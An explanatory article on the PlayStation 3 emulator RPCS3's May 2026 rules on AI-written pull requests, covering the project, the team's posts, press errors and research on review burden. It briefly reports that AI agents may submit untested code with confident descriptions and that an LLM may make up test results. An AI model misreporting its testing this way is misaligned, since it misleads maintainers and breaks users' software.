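# RPCS3's May 2026 rules on AI-generated pull requests

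## RPCS3 and how outside code gets into it

RPCS3 is a free, open-source program that imitates Sony's PlayStation 3 in software so that the console's games can run on an ordinary computer. Anyone may read its code and propose changes. In May 2026 its team publicly asked people to stop submitting poor AI-written code, which it called "slop", and threatened to ban those who did so without disclosing that AI was involved. Days later it published rules on how contributors may use AI. This section explains what the emulator has to do, who maintains it, and how a stranger's code ends up on other people's machines.

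According to RPCS3's website, two programmers known as DH and Hykem founded the project in May 2011 and released it publicly in June 2012. At first it ran only hardware tests and small homebrew programs, which amateurs write for a console. Today it runs commercial games on Windows, Linux, macOS and FreeBSD.

RPCS3 runs some games better than others, and its public list sorts them into five grades. A player can finish a "Playable" game at a decent speed without game-breaking glitches. An "Ingame" game gets past its menus but has serious glitches, runs too slowly or cannot be finished. Games in the lowest three grades never get past their menus. When the AI dispute broke out, Kotaku's *PlayStation 3 Emulator Devs Politely Ask That People Stop Flooding It With* (2026) put the Playable share at 70%. That figure was probably rounded or slightly old, since HotHardware's *RPCS3 Takes Huge Step Towards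 Full PS3 Playability In Major Update* (2026) had already given 73% early in the year. In July, Mahmoud's *PlayStation 3 emulator RPCS3 hits new milestone with 75% of its library* (2026) reported 75.33% of more than 3,500 games, up from around 63% in 2021. By October 21, 2026, the share had reached 80%.

Nearly all the other games in the July count were classed as Ingame. Most of the remaining work is therefore on games that start but later go wrong, and someone has to play them to find the problems.

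### The Cell processor

A PlayStation 3 game consists largely of instructions for the console's main processor, the Cell. A PC processor has a different set of instructions, so RPCS3 has to translate. An interpreter takes one console instruction, carries out the equivalent and moves on to the next, which is simple but slow. A recompiler translates whole blocks of instructions into the PC's own machine code and then runs the result, which is much faster and much harder to get right. RPCS3's recompilers use LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers. (It has nothing to do with LLMs, the AI models that come up later.)

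The Cell is awkward to translate because it combines two kinds of processor on one chip. The PPU is a fairly conventional PowerPC core. The SPUs are small cores for heavy arithmetic, and a game can use six of them. Emulation General Wiki calls the SPU's hardware environment "the furthest thing from a PC processor". Each SPU has 128 registers, the slots that hold the values it is using, and each register is 128 bits wide. Each SPU also has 256 kilobytes of private memory. It cannot read the console's main memory directly, so a separate unit, the memory flow controller, copies data in and out.

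Game studios wrote their code around this arrangement. The emulator therefore has to reproduce the SPU's instructions, its private memory, the copying of data to and from that memory, and the coordination between several SPUs and the PPU running at once. It has to do this on a PC whose cores share one memory. If a copy arrives late, an SPU may work on old data, and the game may hang or draw corrupted graphics. RPCS3 must also imitate the console's graphics chip, the RSX, and the functions of its operating system.

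Official manuals cover only part of what developers need to know. An older revision of RPCS3's *Developer Information* points newcomers to six documents on the Cell and its SPUs, and to a list of graphics commands marked "Partially incomplete". For several other topics, the whole entry is "Ask other developers." A few people hold much of the knowledge, and they also have to deal with incoming code.

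### Why code that compiles can still break a game

RPCS3's developers write in C++, which a compiler turns into a program. The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it doesn't check whether the code matches how a PlayStation 3 behaves. A change can therefore compile without errors and still emulate the console incorrectly.

An RPCS3 blog post about getting the emulator to run on arm64 processors, the kind in recent Macs, gives good examples. The developers had designed the recompiler around x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs. When an x86 processor calls a function, it stores the address to return to in an area of memory called the stack, whereas an arm64 processor keeps it in a register. On arm64, the old design made the processor jump to its current address in an endless loop. An early fix imitated the x86 behaviour and mostly worked, but a block of translated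 code would occasionally overwrite the return address, crashing the game at random.

Some faults affected only a few games. PCs divide memory into pages of 4 kibibytes, as the PlayStation 3 did, while most arm64 systems use pages of at least 16. RPCS3 tracks which pages a game has changed to determine which textures to send to the graphics card again. With larger pages, one small change can force it to resend much more. Most games showed no ill effect and a few became very slow, so someone who tried ten games might well have found no problem. The same post mentions a bug in the OpenGL graphics code that broke shadows in some titles, and a register reserved by macOS whose value would drop to zero while a game was running.

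According to its FAQ, RPCS3 includes no hacks for particular games, so an improvement applies to every game that uses the same function. In April 2026, the developers announced a change to Cell emulation that sped up every game, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 3 emulator makes Cell CPU 'breakthrough' that improves performance in all* (2026). For the same reason, a contributor who repairs one game can damage another that they have never played. Developers call this a regression, meaning that a change has broken or slowed something that worked before.

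### Who does the work

A project's maintainers are the people with authority to review changes and to reject them or merge them into the main code. This Is Game SEA, a gaming site covering the AI dispute, wrote of maintainers in general that they spend huge amounts of "unpaid or underpaid time" on reviewing, testing and managing communities. RPCS3's maintainers do not all work on the same terms. At least one of the project's lead developers is paid, but most of the people who send it code probably are not.

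RPCS3's funding comes from Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly sums. Nekotekina, then the lead core developer, opened a Patreon page in January 2017 and was soon working on the emulator full time. That May, the team announced in *Lead Graphics Developer kd-11 Is Joining Nekotekina's Patreon* (2017) that kd-11 would share the pledges, at first to buy test hardware. According to the team page, patrons' support let kd-11 go full time later that year.

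It is less clear who draws on the fund now. In its README, the introductory page of its code repository, RPCS3 still asks visitors to support "Lead Developers Nekotekina and kd-11". A copy of the team page from November 2025 lists kd-11 and elad335 as the lead developers and Nekotekina as a former one, although his entry still describes him as working full time. The page describes the current developers as working "full-time and part-time" but doesn't specify who gets paid.

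Around them is a larger group of volunteers. One regular contributor, RipleyTom, looks after the servers for online play, which cost about €120 a year. He accepts his own donations, but in *Become a sponsor to RipleyTom* he directs people who just want to support RPCS3 to the official Patreon. Tom's Hardware's *Open source PS3 emulator says its now compatible with over 75 percent* (2026) describes the project as "mostly supported by Patreon and volunteers", which seems about right.

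A small group does most of the work on RPCS3. RPCS3 (2026) lists roughly 120 merged changes by about two dozen people in its March 2026 notes for version 0.0.40. Megamouse, RipleyTom and kd-11 made more than half of those changes.

### The path of a pull request

A newcomer starts by making a personal copy of the code on GitHub, which hosts the project, and edits it on a separate branch of that copy. The FAQ tells contributors to find something to implement or improve, work on it, test it, and send a pull request. A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The project's maintainers review it and accept or reject it.

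A staff member told Keksus (2017), in *Explanation of the different Appveyor builds?*, that anyone could open a PR and that a service would compile it automatically. The resulting program, or build, stayed separate from the main version until someone merged the change. The project has since changed services but still builds each PR separately. Ani, the community manager, told Augusto (2020), in *What is the site address to download developer version ?*, that people who want to test a PR can download its build from the PR itself. Someone who owns an affected game can thus try a change before it reaches everybody else.

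These checks catch code that fails to compile, including code that compiles on Windows but not on Linux. The project also uses googletest, a library for small automated tests of C++ code, which can check that a single function returns the right answer. Checking that a game still renders its shadows correctly is harder. A server would need a copy of the game, the console's firmware and a real graphics card, preferably several, because some bugs appear on only one make. That was why kd-11 wanted patrons to pay for AMD, Nvidia and Intel hardware in 2017.

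The RPCS3 team can test only on the machines it has access to. When the team first got RPCS3 running on Windows for arm64, no member owned such a computer, so they rented a virtual one and tried only sample programs. Mac testing also seems limited. The download page labels the macOS version "Experimental", and every computer that members list on the team page runs Windows, Linux or SteamOS, though kd-11 had access to a Mac for the arm64 work.

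Then a maintainer reads the code. *How to handle Pull Requests* (markus, 2016) describes this review from the contributor's side, and its outline still holds for most projects on GitHub. The maintainer may ask for changes, which the contributor adds to the same branch, and the open PR updates automatically. If the main code has changed in the meantime, the contributor has to rebase, which means reapplying their edits on top of the newest version. At the end, they may have to squash many small edits into one, so that anyone looking for the cause of a fault later has fewer changes to check.

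Once a maintainer merges a change, it probably reaches the first users within about a day, along with any mistakes in it. RPCS3 describes itself as "rolling release software without stable builds" and tells everyone to download the latest build, whereas many projects keep new code out of their stable version for weeks or months. In late November 2025, RPCS3's download page labelled its build with the number of a single PR, the name of the developer who submitted it and a release date. When a user starts the emulator, an updater offers the newest build, and RPCS3 advises against switching the updater off because of "the volume of fixes that roll out each day".

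If a merged change causes problems, maintainers can fix it with another PR or revert it, which undoes the change. The notes to version 0.0.40 include an example of each. PR 18040, by elad335, repairs a function after his own PR 18038. PR 17765, by kd-11, had "TEST" in its title and switched off a graphics feature for users of AMD's Adrenalin driver. It was merged, and kd-11 later reverted it in PR 18114. Neither developer was a newcomer. Reverts are ordinary in emulator work, so a revert alone is poor evidence that the author was careless or used AI.

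Some regressions go unnoticed for years. To help trace them, Ani (2025), in *Introducing the RPCS3 Build Archive*, announced a public collection of every build the automated system had produced in ten years, more than half a terabyte. A tester takes an old build in which a game works and a recent one in which it fails, tries the build halfway between, and keeps halving the gap. With a thousand builds to search, the tester can find the first bad one in about ten tries, and then the change that caused the failure.

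AI tools can now do much of the contributor's part of this process. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text and code that can write both on request. A coding agent uses an LLM to read a codebase, edit files and run commands to complete a task. It is an autonomous agent when it acts, for example by opening a PR or posting comments, without a person approving each step. Vibe coding is making software by prompting an LLM and accepting its code while reading little or none of it.

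An agent can edit RPCS3's code, compile it and fix errors until the build succeeds, then write a confident description of the result. Unless somebody has also given it the firmware, the right hardware and a copy of the game, the change may reach the maintainers before any person or agent has run it.

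## What the RPCS3 team said and did in May 2026

On May 9, 2026, the RPCS3 team wrote on X, "Please stop submitting AI slop code pull requests to RPCS3," and warned that it would start banning people who did so "without disclosing". It added that there were plenty of places online to learn debugging and coding, and told people to use those instead of generating slop "that you don't understand and that doesn't work". The three-sentence post named no contributor or pull request. Kotaku covered it the same day and embedded the dated post.

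The threat was loosely worded. The team might have meant to ban people for hiding their use of AI, for submitting bad code, or only for doing both. Its replies to other users on X partly clarified this.

### The replies on X

PC Gamer's *Popular PlayStation emulator clamps down on AI submissions* gives the fullest account of the replies. When users questioned the post, the team said it objected to undisclosed AI code. "We won't ban if disclosed, except for abuse cases," it wrote, giving the example of "throwing a lot of random slop at us to see what passes reviews". Presumably, then, a contributor who disclosed AI use would not be banned for one bad PR, but could still be banned for sending in dozens. HotHardware quotes a reply in which the team promised to ban "people that do not disclose AI usage".

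The team also explained its low opinion of the AI PRs it was getting. It argued that programmers who understand a problem, its solution and the implementation can write the same code without AI, and that they tend to use LLMs for repetitive refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. It said the AI PRs it had seen were nothing like that. The generalisation about programmers is doubtful, since plenty of experienced ones now have agents write new code too. The team's account of the PRs is more reliable, because it had read them.

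One user asked how the team could be certain that it wasn't rejecting code a person had written. The team replied, "You can't possibly handwrite the type of shit AI slop we have been ..." which Kotaku's writer picked out as a favourite response. That answer covers only the worst cases, because a maintainer can't tell from quality alone whether a beginner or an LLM wrote a mediocre pull request.

Some of the people arguing with the team thought its hostility to AI was holding the project back. The team replied that RPCS3 had "reached maturity with 70% playable games" years earlier, before LLMs mattered, according to Neowin's *RPCS3 says "learn to code" as it bans autonomous AI agents from*. The 70% figure doesn't fit that timeline very well. The Playable share was still around 63% in 2021, so RPCS3 must have passed 70% after that, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The broader point holds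 up, though, because RPCS3 could already run most of the console's library before coding agents were available.

Others called the team hypocritical. Techopedia quotes a commenter who claimed that the developers use AI too and "just hide it better because you actually have real coding experience". The commenter seems to have offered no evidence that the developers used AI, and the remark about coding experience somewhat supports the team's complaint about people who lacked it.

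### The macOS build and the reverted changes

The team gave two reasons for its anger in its replies. It was receiving more and more AI-generated PRs, particularly for the macOS build, and it had already merged some bad ones that it then had to remove.

Only one member of the team uses macOS, and that person does most of the testing on Apple systems. The other maintainers can review the code in a macOS PR but can't easily run it, so each new one adds to that person's queue. If a contributor uses a coding agent to produce a second attempt in minutes, the same person has to test that too.

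The team did not explain why the macOS build attracted so many of these PRs. One plausible reason is that it has many visible faults. *Accepting request 1350921 from Emulators* (Guerrero, 2026) lists more than 300 changes to RPCS3, logged when the Linux distribution openSUSE updated its copy of the emulator to the version of May 5. Several are repairs to the Mac build, including one titled "Fix GH & brew breaking macOS builds again". ("GH" is probably GitHub, and "brew" is Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs.) In another, the developers opted out of Game Mode, a macOS feature meant to help games run smoothly, because it was slowing the emulator down. They restored it after the makers of a graphics library fixed the underlying fault. A Mac owner who runs into such a problem might well try to fix it with a coding agent.

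The team wrote that it had been forced to revert "a few slop PRs that caused big regressions a few times". It did not name these merged PRs or say they were macOS changes, although PC Gamer reports this complaint next to the one about macOS, and readers could easily take the two as one.

Public accounts do not identify the reverted PRs, but one pair of changes, both concerning Apple's ARM64 processors, would fit. One is titled "Fix race condition in memory_decommit/memory_reset on Apple ARM64". A race condition is a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order, and the two functions named in the title release and clear blocks of memory. The other change removed "redundant" ifdef blocks, which are code that the compiler includes only for a particular kind of machine. Retro Replay's *RPCS3 Git Update (April 25, 2026)* (2026) lists both changes as new in that day's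 build, and its *RPCS3 Git Update (April 30, 2026)* (2026) lists both as reverted in the build five days later. The post on X followed nine days after that.

In Guerrero's log, these are the only two entries whose titles begin with "Revert". The platform and timing match the team's complaint, but nothing in the log or the build notes connects either change with AI. Experienced programmers often get race conditions wrong, and RPCS3's own lead developers have had work reverted. The team also wrote of reverting slop "a few times", so at least some of the cases it had in mind were probably older or had other titles. These two changes may be examples of what the team meant, but it would be unfair to blame their author on this evidence.

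In the rules it published afterwards, the team complained that bad changes had broken functionality "for all users", which also makes the macOS explanation look incomplete. A fault confined to the Mac build would affect only Mac users, so either some of the bad changes touched code that every version of RPCS3 shares, or the team was writing loosely.

### The "AI Use" section of the README

The team then added rules to the contributors' part of the project's README, in four short paragraphs under the heading "AI Use".

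The opening paragraph allows people to use AI tools for research and for reverse engineering, which means working out how something functions by examining it. Emulator developers do this often because the official manuals leave so much out. The team then says it expects contributors to "fully own and understand all code they submit". It also requires all communication with the team, including code, code comments and GitHub comments, to come from the human contributor, "not an AI agent acting autonomously".

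The team says it made the rules because of a rise in "untested and unverified AI-generated slop", which wastes maintainers' time and in worse cases gets merged and breaks the emulator. Repeated violations will lead to a ban from the repository. The team also asks people to respect everyone's time.

The third paragraph covers disclosure, and its opening words are the only bold text in the section. When an AI agent or automated tool opens a PR, the description must state how far AI was involved, specifying which parts AI generated and what testing or review a person did before submission. Maintainers may close a PR without reviewing it if the disclosure is missing.

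Anyone unsure about their work can open a GitHub issue to discuss it publicly or contact a maintainer on Discord.

These penalties differ a little from the ones on X, where the team had threatened to ban people for not disclosing. Under the README, a missing disclosure may get a PR closed, while bans are for "repeated violations", and the team does not say which violations count. The README also omits the team's promise not to ban people who disclose, so most newcomers, who will presumably read only the README, won't learn of it.

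The team announced the rules in a second post on X, dated May 11, which GamingOnLinux reproduces in full. The post began, "Our guidelines for submitting AI-generated code are now up in our repository!" The team then said it was blocking its critics, whom it called "AI bros seething on our socials", and told them to learn to code and "leave behind something useful to humanity" instead of peddling slop.

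Outlets disagree slightly about the dates. Neowin wrote that the rules came "just a day after" the original post, and so did TweakTown's *RPCS3 updates its contribution guidelines after AI-generated 'slop' pull requests caused regressions*. Counting from May 9, that would be May 10, a day before the team announced them. Both dates could be right if the team edited the README on the 10th and posted about it on the 11th. The difference may also come from time zones, since a post sent on the evening of May 9 in America is dated May 10 in Europe.

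The text was public by May 11, because *AI policy for development* (2026), which the developers of the PlayStation Portable emulator PPSSPP adapted from RPCS3's rules, took effect that day. Guerrero's log contains no change about AI rules up to May 5. Public accounts do not identify the commit (the recorded change) that added the section, so the best estimate is that it was added between May 9 and May 11.

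### How the press reported it

Kotaku published its article before the rules existed, so it covered the threatened bans and the insults but not what the team would accept. Later articles could use the README text, and several printed nearly all of it, but they did not always describe it correctly.

The most common mistake was to make the rules sound like a ban. Neowin wrote in its headline that RPCS3 was banning "autonomous AI agents from project". This has some basis, because the rules forbid agents to communicate with the team in a contributor's place. But the disclosure paragraph explicitly covers PRs "opened by AI agents", and the team is unlikely to have told people how to label such PRs if it meant to refuse them all. A short summary elsewhere on Neowin's site was more accurate. It described a ban on "the undisclosed use of AI in pull requests", though this is still closer to the posts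 on X than to the README.

The team does not appear to have banned AI-written code in general. It asks contributors to state which parts of a PR are AI-generated, and it called its rules "guidelines for submitting AI-generated code". GamingOnLinux concluded that the team was "not actually against AI code", and PC Gamer's *'Please stop submitting AI slop code'* also stressed that the project had not banned AI tools outright. However, the README permits AI for research and reverse engineering and never mentions writing code, so a strict reader could argue that AI-written code is banned.

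Notebookcheck's *PS3 emulator RPCS3's team is asking AI vibe coders to 'stop peddling* was more misleading. It presented one long quotation as the announcement of the new rules. The quotation combines two sentences from the README, the reply about slop that nobody could write by hand, and the attack on "AI bros" from the May 11 post, without marking where one text ends and the next begins. Someone who trusted the article would think that RPCS3 had put swearing and insults into its official contribution rules, which are actually rather polite. The headline's quoted phrase about peddling "AI-generated slop" appears in neither post. Time Extension's *Learn How To Code* covered the same material and kept the posts and the rules separate.

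Other coverage contained smaller errors. HotHardware said that nobody who works on RPCS3 gets paid, but Patreon supporters have paid for full-time development since 2017. Notebookcheck said the team had "done everything by hand", which is more than the team claimed in the replies that other outlets quote. The second PC Gamer article described a growing number of macOS PRs as "the majority" of all the AI PRs. It also described the one member who uses macOS as the only developer with the necessary Apple hardware. That may be true, but kd-11 at least had access to a Mac when the team was working on arm64 support.

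These articles rely almost entirely on what the team posted. None of them identifies a specific PR or includes the view of anyone whose PR the team rejected. The maintainers are in the best position to know what they have received, and they have little to gain from inventing reverts that the project's public history could contradict. Several outlets also reported similar complaints from the developers of Godot, a free game engine, which makes RPCS3's account more believable. Still, the team did not say in its posts how many AI PRs it had received, what share of the total they made up, or when the rise began.

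### After May

The rules seem not to have changed since. Copies of the README from June 16 and June 24, 2026, have the same "AI Use" text that the outlets printed in May, and no report of a later change had appeared by early December.

No report of a ban from the repository had appeared. The team announced that it was blocking people on X, but that only keeps them away from its posts and doesn't stop them from opening a pull request. It may have banned contributors from the repository without telling anyone. GitHub doesn't publish which accounts a project has blocked, so a ban would become known only if the team or the banned person mentioned it.

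The team returned to the subject of AI in September, over graphics. A player had used third-party tools to get RPCS3 working with DLSS 5, Nvidia's AI rendering technology. The Chinese gaming site 3DM reported in *PS3模拟器RPCS3团队炮轰DLSS5* (2026) that the team dismissed the resulting images as AI slop and ruled out building the feature into the emulator. The team wanted to preserve PlayStation 3 games as they were, without a renderer that altered their art, but it would not stop players from adding DLSS 5 themselves. Some players agreed with the team, while others asked why it couldn't be an optional setting. The team did not change its rules for contributors.

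## What counts as AI slop, and what it costs reviewers

The RPCS3 team never published a definition of slop. In its first post on X, the team complained about code that doesn't work and that the sender doesn't understand, and in the RPCS3 README it complained about code that is "untested and unverified". Based on these complaints, the team uses "AI slop" to mean AI-generated code that a contributor submits without understanding, testing or otherwise checking it, and that usually doesn't work.

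The word "usually" allows for a patch that happens to fix the bug even though the contributor never ran it and can't explain it. On a strict reading of the post, this patch isn't slop, because it works. The README's wording would still cover it, and that seems the better reading, because a maintainer who opens the PR doesn't yet know that the code works and has to do all the checking that the contributor skipped. The definition therefore depends mainly on what the contributor did before submitting.

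The team was using the word differently in September 2026 when, as 3DM reported, it called DLSS 5 images slop.

### AI-assisted code, bad code and spam

A programmer can have an agent write an entire change without producing slop if they read the result, understand it and test it in the games it affects. Some other projects apply the same standard. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, quotes the pi-mono project's rule: "Using AI to write code is fine", but submitting slop "without understanding it is not". The developer of the open-source game Mindustry is stricter and threatens to block anyone who sends a lot of code that is "obviously written by AI".

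Bad code written by hand is harder to separate from slop. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), an analysis of 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News, uses three marks of slop from earlier research: it looks competent on the surface, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can produce it in bulk. A beginner's bad patch usually looks like a beginner's work, and it probably took an evening to write. Its mistakes can also help the reviewer. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used to see from a patch what had confused its author, but now finds that "these gaps are smeared by LLM".

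Unlike spammers, who have a commercial or criminal purpose, people who send slop may sincerely want to help. But the RPCS3 team's example of abuse, throwing "random slop" at reviewers to see what gets through, is much closer to spam, because someone who does that hardly cares which of their PRs are good.

Maintainers elsewhere apply the label more broadly than RPCS3's description suggests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 1,786 PRs, up to the end of July 2026, that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. Some of the reasons in the maintainers' comments match RPCS3's complaints. 64 PRs contained a fix that didn't solve the problem, 67 lacked enough evidence of testing and 42 failed to build. But maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases,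 and in 117 they said only that the PR looked AI-generated. They gave no reason in 439 cases.

Some of those PRs may well have contained sound code, or code a person wrote. Only 4.1% of the authors protested, which suggests false accusations were rare, though a newcomer who gets a brusque rejection may leave without protesting.

### Why reviewing slop is expensive

The argument about cost has three premises, the first of which is that code has become cheap to produce. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose developers were each spending an average of $856 a month on the coding agent Claude Code by April 2026. That works out at roughly $20 per PR for professionals who use the tool heavily. A hobbyist who already pays for a subscription may spend nothing extra on one more patch. Afroz and colleagues point out that, until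 recently, a plausible contribution took sustained effort and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many maintainers received.

The second premise is that AI has reduced the work of reviewing code less than the work of writing it. A reviewer has to judge whether a change works, whether it fits the design and whether anyone will be able to maintain it. AI can help with reading the code, but it helps much less with testing a game on real hardware. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) also note in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that an AI reviewer raises false alarms, which a person then has to check. They argue that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a human must approve any part of each one.

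The third premise is that reviewers are few. This is true of RPCS3, which has a handful of regular developers and one macOS tester. If a project's review queue doubles, it can't train another expert on the Cell processor in a few weeks to keep up.

If all three hold, the contributor saves time by making more work for the maintainer. One reviewer quoted by Baltes and colleagues complained, "They're literally just using you to do their job". Economists call this an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who caused it.

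Such a PR also saves the maintainer only a few minutes if they could get the same patch by giving the same model the same prompt. An outsider can still help by testing the patch, which submitters of slop haven't done, especially on a computer or with a game that the maintainer doesn't have.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for RPCS3. Suppose that reviewing a PR takes 2 hours, a good PR saves the maintainers 10 hours of their own work, and a bad one saves them nothing. If *p* is the share of PRs that are good, each review takes 2 hours and saves an average of 10*p* hours. Reviewing stops saving time overall when *p* falls to 2/10, or 20%. In general, the break-even share is the time a review takes divided by the time a good PR saves.

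Suppose newcomers send 20 PRs a month, of which 8 (40%) are good. Reviewing them all takes the maintainers 40 hours and saves them 80. Then people with coding agents start sending another 30 PRs a month, all bad. Now only 8 of 50 PRs (16%) are good, and reviewing everything takes 100 hours but still saves only 80. The good contributors haven't changed anything, but the maintainers would save time overall by closing every newcomer's PR unread. If they have only 40 hours for reviews, they will get through 20 of the 50 PRs and find about three of the good ones.

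The break-even share depends quite a lot on how much work bad PRs create. Suppose reviewers miss one bad PR in ten, and each one they merge takes 20 hours to trace and undo. Every bad PR then adds another 2 hours of work on average, and the break-even share rises from 20% to 33%. RPCS3 has had to revert several merged slop PRs.

If the bad PRs are instead so obviously bad that a maintainer can reject each one in 15 minutes and never merges one by mistake, the threshold drops to about 3%. Obviously bad PRs are a nuisance, but a project can survive many of them. Bad PRs that look right are a greater burden, so the surface competence of AI code probably matters more to the total burden than the number of submissions.

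The example leaves out the chance that a beginner whose first PR wastes two hours of review time may become a regular contributor, and eventually a maintainer. That is a good reason to review beginners' work even below the break-even share, but it doesn't apply to someone who sends one generated patch and never comes back.

### How agent-written PRs fare

Much of the research on agent-written PRs uses *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 PRs by five coding agents on GitHub. Its data ends on August 1, 2025, so the agents in it are far weaker than current ones.

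Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 9,799 closed PRs from this collection that had at least one human comment. Maintainers had merged 63% of them. Raskin and colleagues cite a merge rate of about 85% from a study of 291 projects before AI coding tools existed, but the projects differ, so the comparison is rough. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four of the agents.

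A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected PRs and found a clear technical failure in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and the reason for the rest wasn't visible. Of 364 merged PRs, 15% had needed a reviewer to give feedback or fix the code, but the researchers did not measure how long that took.

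In a fairer comparison, which *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises from earlier work, maintainers merged PRs made with Claude Code less often than human PRs from the same authors and projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) adds that developers often had to revise Claude Code's work substantially even when they accepted it. This suggests that the agents of 2025 produced somewhat worse PRs, and that strangers' carelessness explains only part of the gap.

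There is less evidence that people who use agents abandon their PRs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,707 PRs from the same collection. Of the 2,364 that received human feedback, 3.8% were rejected after more than 14 days without a follow-up commit. This strict definition of abandonment misses forgotten PRs that are still open. Even so, 3.8% is a small share, and abandonment is a familiar problem in open source. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) examines 14,234 stalled PRs from just 19 popular projects.

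Dao and colleagues also found that 28% of the agents' PRs were merged within about a minute. Nobody reviews a stranger's code that fast, so many of these probably came from people running agents on their own projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that the collection doesn't separate autonomous agents from agents a person called on. RPCS3 therefore can't use the collection's merge rates to work out what share of strangers' AI PRs would be good, the number the worked example needs.

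These studies count comments or measure the time between events, not the hours a review takes. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, half of the slop PRs that maintainers closed unmerged were closed within about six hours, and the typical one had a single comment. Maintainers may have spotted them at a glance, or someone may have spent an afternoon trying to make one work before giving up.

Reviewers are clearly looking at pull requests (PRs) less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. The share of PRs formally reviewed by another person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted PRs than for the rest. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted PRs as they had on PRs in early 2024. The figure for PRs without traceable AI use was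 46%, so those were getting less attention too.

### Has slop really flooded open source?

Afroz and colleagues tried to measure the effect on open source as a whole. They used a statistical model and more than two million PRs and issues from 294 widely used repositories to estimate what would have happened after the start of 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. They then compared this estimate with what did happen. The number of PRs rose, and the share that maintainers merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the estimate. AI slop would explain the drop well, but the method can't rule out other changes that began in 2025.

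Raskin and colleagues' results suggest the problem is much more concentrated. Only 76 of their 10,000 repositories had any PRs marked as slop, and two of those repositories accounted for 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five such PRs. The true numbers must be higher, because many maintainers close these PRs without calling them slop. Even so, a typical project was probably not overwhelmed by slop in mid-2026, while a few popular ones were getting a great deal. The monthly count peaked at 342 in May 2026, the same month RPCS3 issued its rules.

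The median PR labeled slop changed 37 lines in two files. The median author sent one such PR, though one author sent 52. Maintainers merged only 0.6% of these PRs, but that rate is weak evidence about AI code in general, because maintainers are unlikely to label a PR slop if they want to merge it.

In February 2026, Adriaan de Jongh, an independent game developer, wrote that Godot was receiving countless undisclosed AI PRs. He said in the post, which Kotaku quotes, that the changes often made no sense and that "users don't understand their own changes". Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, replied that the PRs were "draining and demoralizing".

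In PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, Verschelde describes a cost that merge rates don't measure. Several times a day, Godot's maintainers had to "second guess every PR from new contributors". They had to work out whether the author had tested the code or an LLM had made up the test results, and whether a mistake was the AI's or a beginner's honest error. When asked whether they had used AI, suspicious contributors usually said they had used it only to write the description, because their English was poor, and this was surely true of some of them.

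Godot's team had prided itself on helping newcomers improve their code, and Verschelde didn't know how long it could continue. The only workable solution Verschelde saw was money to pay more maintainers. This is one maintainer's account, without counts, but it describes the same mechanism as the worked example, in which bad PRs make reviewers less willing to spend time on good ones.

### Evidence that AI code can be good enough

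The best evidence against the gloomier claims comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged PRs. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 PRs a month to 44.3. By the end, about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written work, and PRs had grown larger.

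At a company that wrote nearly all its code with AI, the share of PRs that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written PR with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that AI code is not inherently slop, since slop should have led to constant reverts.

He and colleagues caution that counting reverts captures sudden breakage but misses defects that surface slowly, and that a company that reviews less closely may also notice fewer faults. The gain in output was concentrated in newer code. In repositories from before 2022, it was about 12%, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. That finding is relevant to RPCS3, which dates from 2011.

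The same study strongly supports the argument about the burden on reviewers. The number of PRs tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company avoided a backlog largely by having people review less of the code. The share of PRs reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, increasing their coverage from roughly 19% to 84%.

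Benchmarks also suggest that AI code is improving. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had maintainers judge PRs that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for a standard coding test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the PRs that passed the test's automatic checks, though the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) then presented a benchmark designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. It was built at Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each agent tested works alone on a real issue from an open-source project, and its patch must pass hidden tests and meet maintainers' criteria, including one on the risk of regressions. The best model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) scored 49.1% on version 2.0,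 which Cognition launched in October 2026.

Taking the benchmark score to mean that half of all AI PRs to RPCS3 are good would be too generous. At that rate, reviewing them would be well worthwhile on the figures in the worked example. But the benchmark supplies a real issue and a working copy of the project, while someone sending a patch to RPCS3 may have misunderstood the fault and may not own the game. The maintainers who wrote the benchmark's criteria had also done much of the reviewer's work in advance, whereas the reviewer of an ordinary PR still has to find out whether it is good.

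### Why employees differ from strangers

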